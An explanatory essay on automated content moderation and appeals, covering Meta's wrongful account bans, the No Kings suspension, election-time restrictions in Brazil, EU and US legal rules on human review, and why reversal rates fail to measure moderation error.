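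Some cases depend on facts that no log contains, such as whether a manager gave phone approval for an unusual login. More models reading the same logs can't supply those facts, so the system has to get them from someone who knows.

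## What can someone who was wrongly blocked do?

Someone who was wrongly blocked can appeal, and in the European Union most platforms may not let software alone decide the appeal. But an appeal starts only after the harm, and only if the person finds out about the block and knows where to object. In 2026 some people who lost accounts on Meta's platforms made no progress until a newspaper or a court stepped in.

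### What an appeal needs

The blocked person can start an appeal even when the classifier's confidence was too high to trigger abstention. An appeal can therefore correct high-confidence errors, such as the harmless files that MalConv scored above 0.999. The person needs to be told about the block, given a reason specific enough to answer, and offered a way to appeal that still works after they lose the account. The reviewer needs to be able to reach a different decision, with a deadline short enough for the correction to matter.

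A weakness at any step limits the whole process:

share of wrongful blocks corrected = share of people who notice × share who can reach the form × share of those who use it × share of their appeals decided correctly

If these shares are 95%, 60%, 30% and 80%, the process corrects 14% of wrongful blocks. A perfect judge would raise this only to 17%, while a form that everyone could reach would raise it to 23%. If twice as many people used the existing form, the figure would be 27%.

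### Accounts that Meta banned

Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed. A week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the case from a New York Times investigation.

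Constantin describes that refusal as automated. That month Meta had announced that AI would play a larger part in handling appeals, but that people would keep a key role in high-risk decisions such as appeals over disabled accounts. A user can't check whether a person took part, because the reply looks the same either way. Meta's spokesman said that its older tools, not its new AI models, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

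Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. If the hackers had posted the material, reviewing it again would only have confirmed the verdict, but the login records could have shown that somebody else was using the account.

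The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) suggests that such complaints are common. It was the Board's first case about a permanent ban, and it drew more than 750 usable public comments, mostly from users who didn't understand their bans or thought the reasons were wrong. Many said they couldn't appeal, had received no explanation or couldn't download their content. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta's support service, and Meta then banned the new account for evading the first ban. People with grievances are more likely to comment, so the comments don't measure how often this happens.

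The Board agreed with the ban because the account had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, but it criticised almost everything around the decision. One of Meta's pages listed a 30-day restriction after five strikes, and another listed it after ten. Instagram had no temporary suspension for breaking the rules. The only intermediate penalty was a ban on live broadcasting, a feature open only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers.

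The Oversight Board wants platforms to tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, to let them argue their case in writing, and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. Banned users should still be able to see the reasons and the appeal form, for instance on a status page outside the account. These are principles, not formal recommendations, and the Board has no power to hear account appeals. Meta welcomed the decision and promised to review the Board's points, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

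Account recovery also attracts thieves. Constantin mentions that in May hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Anyone should be able to file an appeal, but restoring access should require proof of identity.

The threatened journalist had trouble getting help too. Meta reviewed the threats against her only after she complained to employees she knew, and the Board observed that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. Better access to a competent reviewer would help both the people Meta wrongly bans and those it fails to protect.

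### Ninety minutes during a protest

On 17 October 2026 the No Kings coalition, an American protest movement, held a national day of action to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, while events were at their height, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours.

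People who are given the wrong reason for a block may leave the evidence that matters out of their appeal. Meta's first explanation, from its head of communications, Andy Stone, was unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day Stone said that Meta's network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts. An organiser could answer the first explanation by pointing to the protest, but would have to answer the second by showing who ran the tool and why.

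No ordinary appeal would have been fast enough. Even a reviewer who met a two-hour deadline could have reached the case after the suspension had ended. If Stone's second explanation is right, Meta might have done better to cut off only the tool and leave the page visible while someone checked.

### Brazil's presidential election

On 23 September, less than two weeks before Brazilians voted in the first round, Meta blocked political advertising by the campaign page of the president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Its explanation was that "some of its activities don't follow our rules", but it did not name the activities or the rules (Martins, 2026, *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions*). The campaign appealed and asked for its account back within six hours (Luiz, 2026, *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno*). Meta lifted the restriction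 within a week.

Less prominent users had more trouble. On 6 October, several student groups in Rio Grande do Sul lost their Instagram accounts at the same moment. The groups said they were given no warning or explanation. On 17 October, Balduino (2026) reported in *Justiça Federal manda Meta restabelecer contas estudantis do RS* that a federal court had given Meta two days to restore the accounts. By then, about half of the campaign for the 25 October run-off was over.

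On 10 October, Lula's campaign accused Meta before the Superior Electoral Court of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The complaint alleged much more than wrongful blocks, including biased recommendations and mistranslated comments. Five days later the court ordered Meta to treat the campaigns equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day of non-compliance. Meta then missed a 72-hour deadline to provide information, and the court doubled the daily fine, according to Gazeta de Novo's *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta dar informações sobre igualdade de campanhas* (2026).

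Meta's reply to the court listed 17 measures. Under one, a person would check within two hours whenever software restricted a presidential candidate's advertising account. EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026) describes this as ordered by the court rather than offered by Meta. The review is a strong safeguard because the campaign doesn't have to notice the restriction or ask for a review. But it covered only presidential campaigns' ad accounts, so it didn't help the student groups.

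Meta denied political interference and blamed technical errors. It told the court that outside studies had ignored differences between the campaigns' online strategies and had counted repeated views. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. But the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that restrictions had affected Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors differed by candidate, which it thought undermined Meta's technical explanation.

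*Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) describes more than 1,100 user reports of bans, blocked features or sudden drops in reach. Over 90% came from Lula supporters. Some users said Meta had labelled activist posts as terrorism or child abuse. Dias directs CTRL+Z, the campaign group that collected the reports, and people who had heard of the group may already have been mostly Lula supporters. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of bias, though the individual cases may still be errors.

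A classifier can also make one-sided errors without anyone intending them. If one campaign's supporters adopt a slogan or style of image that was absent from the training data, most of the false positives will affect them. To check whether this had happened, an investigator would need Meta's records of automatic restrictions on comparable accounts from both sides.

The court didn't get records of that quality. On 10 November it unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais for providing incomplete information. The lead judge complained of foreign-language documents, aggregated data and generic statements, according to JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026). The fine covers nine days of non-compliance, and the judge rejected a further penalty for disrespecting the court (Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*).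 It equals about four minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The court hasn't decided whether Meta favoured a candidate and has set no date for a final judgment.

The fine came after Lula had won the run-off, too late to affect either campaign. The Rio Times' *Meta Oversight Board Flags 2 Election Errors* (2026) reports that, before the vote, Meta's Oversight Board cited recurring failures involving Lula's ad accounts and the No Kings page.

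Federal prosecutors have asked for much more in a separate civil suit. Nery (2026), in *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral*, reports that they allege more than 1,000 cases of disproportionate moderation and want human review, with a fine of 500,000 reais per account if Meta fails to comply. CTRL+Z (2026), in *#MetaAssumeEsseBO*, says the suit also seeks to ban blocks decided by an algorithm alone. Prosecutors separately recommended that Meta notify every affected user, open a free channel for objections and pay for an independent audit.

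### When the law requires a person

The EU's Digital Services Act takes a more moderate position than the Brazilian prosecutors. A platform may block a post or an account automatically, but Article 17 requires it to give the user specific reasons and disclose any use of automation. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide those complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which should normally decide within 90 days but can't bind the platform.

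The Hansons ran their business from Portugal, so these rules should have covered them. The refusal Constantin quotes may have meant only that Meta itself would not review the decision again. Even so, the Act requires a platform that rejects a complaint to tell the user about the option of outside review.

The word "supervision" is the weak point of Article 20(6), because the Act sets no minimum time for reviewing an appeal and doesn't require staff to look at new evidence. An employee who approved a language model's recommendation every five seconds would get through 5,760 appeals in an eight-hour day, and the platform could still claim to comply despite adding very little human judgement.

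Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to banks and shops as well as platforms. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a company that only supplies a fraud score may be responsible for the block that follows.

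In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. Under the new wording, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This would remove a common objection to automatic decisions but keep the right to contest them. The change won't take effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Britain has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows significant automated decisions on most legal grounds unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People in Britain keep the right to an explanation and to human intervention.

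| Rule | When a person must be involved | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | When the platform decides a complaint | Customers of banks and antivirus companies; users of small platforms |
| GDPR, Article 22 | When someone contests a significant automatic decision | Organisations; people who suffer only minor blocks |
| Brazilian prosecutors' demand | Before the block | Everyone, unless a court grants it |

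### Penalties for removing too late

Other laws push platforms towards faster removal. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request. The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image was lawful.

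Let q be the probability that a request is justified, L the expected penalty for leaving the image up, and w the platform's own cost if it removes a lawful image. Removal is the cheaper choice when q × L exceeds (1 − q) × w, or:

q > w ÷ (w + L)

Suppose the penalty is $50,000, the chance of paying it is one in 100, and a wrongful removal costs the platform $5 in lost business. Then L is $500, and the platform saves money by removing anything with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful. That threshold would rise to 50% only if a wrongful removal also cost the platform $500. The person who posted the lawful image may lose far more than $5, but the platform's calculation doesn't include that loss.

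The 48-hour deadline adds to the pressure on the platform. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive at once and each takes half an hour to check. Ten reviewers working two eight-hour days can check 320 before the deadline. The safest course for the platform is to remove the images in the other 680 requests without looking at them. If one in ten of those requests is mistaken or malicious, the platform removes 68 lawful images.

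Under American copyright law, an uploader who objects to a removal can send a counter-notice, and the platform generally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. The Take It Down Act has no equivalent, for a good reason: restoring a real intimate image for even a day could badly hurt the person shown in it. But a platform could still hide the image immediately, keep a copy, tell the uploader and have a person check the removal within a few days.

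The EU's rule on terrorist content has an even shorter deadline of one hour, but it starts only when a public authority issues a removal order. An official has therefore already judged the item, whereas anyone can send a request under the American law. Platforms that systematically miss the EU deadline risk fines of up to 4% of their worldwide turnover, which gives them a reason to remove doubtful posts before any order arrives. This reasoning shows that the incentive favors removal, but not how many lawful posts have been removed because of it.

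### What a reversal rate leaves out

Platforms often report a reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 30,000 of the removals, and 12,000 appeals succeed. The reversal rate is 40%. The table shows two platforms that would both report these numbers, assuming every appeal is decided correctly.

| | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
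| Wrongful removals | 20,000 (2%) | 300,000 (30%) |
| Share of wrongly blocked users who appeal | 60% | 4% |
| Successful appeals | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Failed appeals | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |

Write N for the number of removals, A for appeals and R for reversals. All that the figures establish is a range:

R ÷ N ≤ share of removals that were wrong ≤ (N − (A − R)) ÷ N

Here it runs from 1.2% to 98.2%. YouTube's 50% reversal rate in the spring of 2020 has the same limitation.

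People who were wrongly blocked may not appeal because they never saw the notice or gave up. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, reversed most of the automatic fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Platforms sometimes suggest that people who don't appeal know they broke the rules, which is probably true of many.

Recent transparency figures mostly count actions rather than errors. According to CTRL+Z, Meta admitted to prosecutors that it had automatically blocked 206,910 pieces of content in Brazil between 1 and 5 October 2026. Prosecutors found that many of these blocks had no individual justification, which is a fault in the notice but doesn't prove that the content was harmless. Even if all 1,100 of CTRL+Z's user reports had concerned those five days and proved correct, they would show only that at least about 0.5% of the blocks were wrong, not how much higher the error rate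 might be.

The EU's database has the same gap on a larger scale. It recorded about 1.6 billion fully automated decisions in six months. If one in 1,000 was wrong, that would be 1.6 million wrongful actions, but readers can't work out the actual error rate from the count.

A platform can also lower its reversal rate by making its appeals process worse. If the platform in the example wrongly rejects half of the justified appeals, the rate falls from 40% to 20% and its classifier appears to make half as many mistakes. Hiding the appeal form would also reduce the number of reversals.

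Appeal statistics are more useful for detecting changes. A sudden jump in reversals for one language, rule or type of file probably means something has gone wrong there, provided the appeal process itself hasn't changed. To estimate the overall error rate, the platform has to check a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed. In a sample of 200, the platform with few errors would find about four mistakes and the other about 60. Reviewing all 200 at two minutes each would take less than seven hours.

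### How much automation is acceptable?

In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued that the automated moderation that platforms were adopting during the pandemic should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Writing for the EFF in July 2026, York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, no longer expected it to be temporary. In the second part of the series, they argue that accountability has to keep pace with it. So the EFF is not asking platforms to go back to having humans moderate everything.

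SMEX (2026), a digital-rights organisation, told Meta's Oversight Board that notices need to give reasons and an accessible way to challenge the decision. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues write in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that unexplained enforcement makes users feel powerless and resentful. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

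Meta reports that its models make, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers and catch more violations. If so, requiring a person to make each decision would leave more users wrongly blocked. This is a strong argument for automating first decisions, if the figures hold for new kinds of content. It is much weaker for appeals, because by then the user can supply facts that neither the model nor the original reviewer had. The averages are even less reassuring during elections. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that Wallace quotes, called reliance on automated and crowdsourced oversight during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

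Cost is not a convincing reason to automate appeals completely. Suppose users appealed against 3% of TikTok's 184 million quarterly removals, as YouTube's uploaders did in 2020, and each appeal took a person two minutes to decide. About 260 reviewers working eight hours every day could decide all the appeals, whereas confirming the automatic removals in advance would take about 2,000. An easier form would bring in more appeals, but if users appealed against 10% of removals, the platform would need only about 850 reviewers.

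Users should have more protection against a wrongful permanent ban than against the wrongful removal of a single post, because a ban can take away a business, years of photographs and the means to appeal all at once. A platform could let software suspend an account but require a person to confirm the ban before anything is deleted. This wouldn't have helped No Kings, whose loss was complete within 90 minutes, but a person would have reviewed the Hansons' bans while their accounts still existed.
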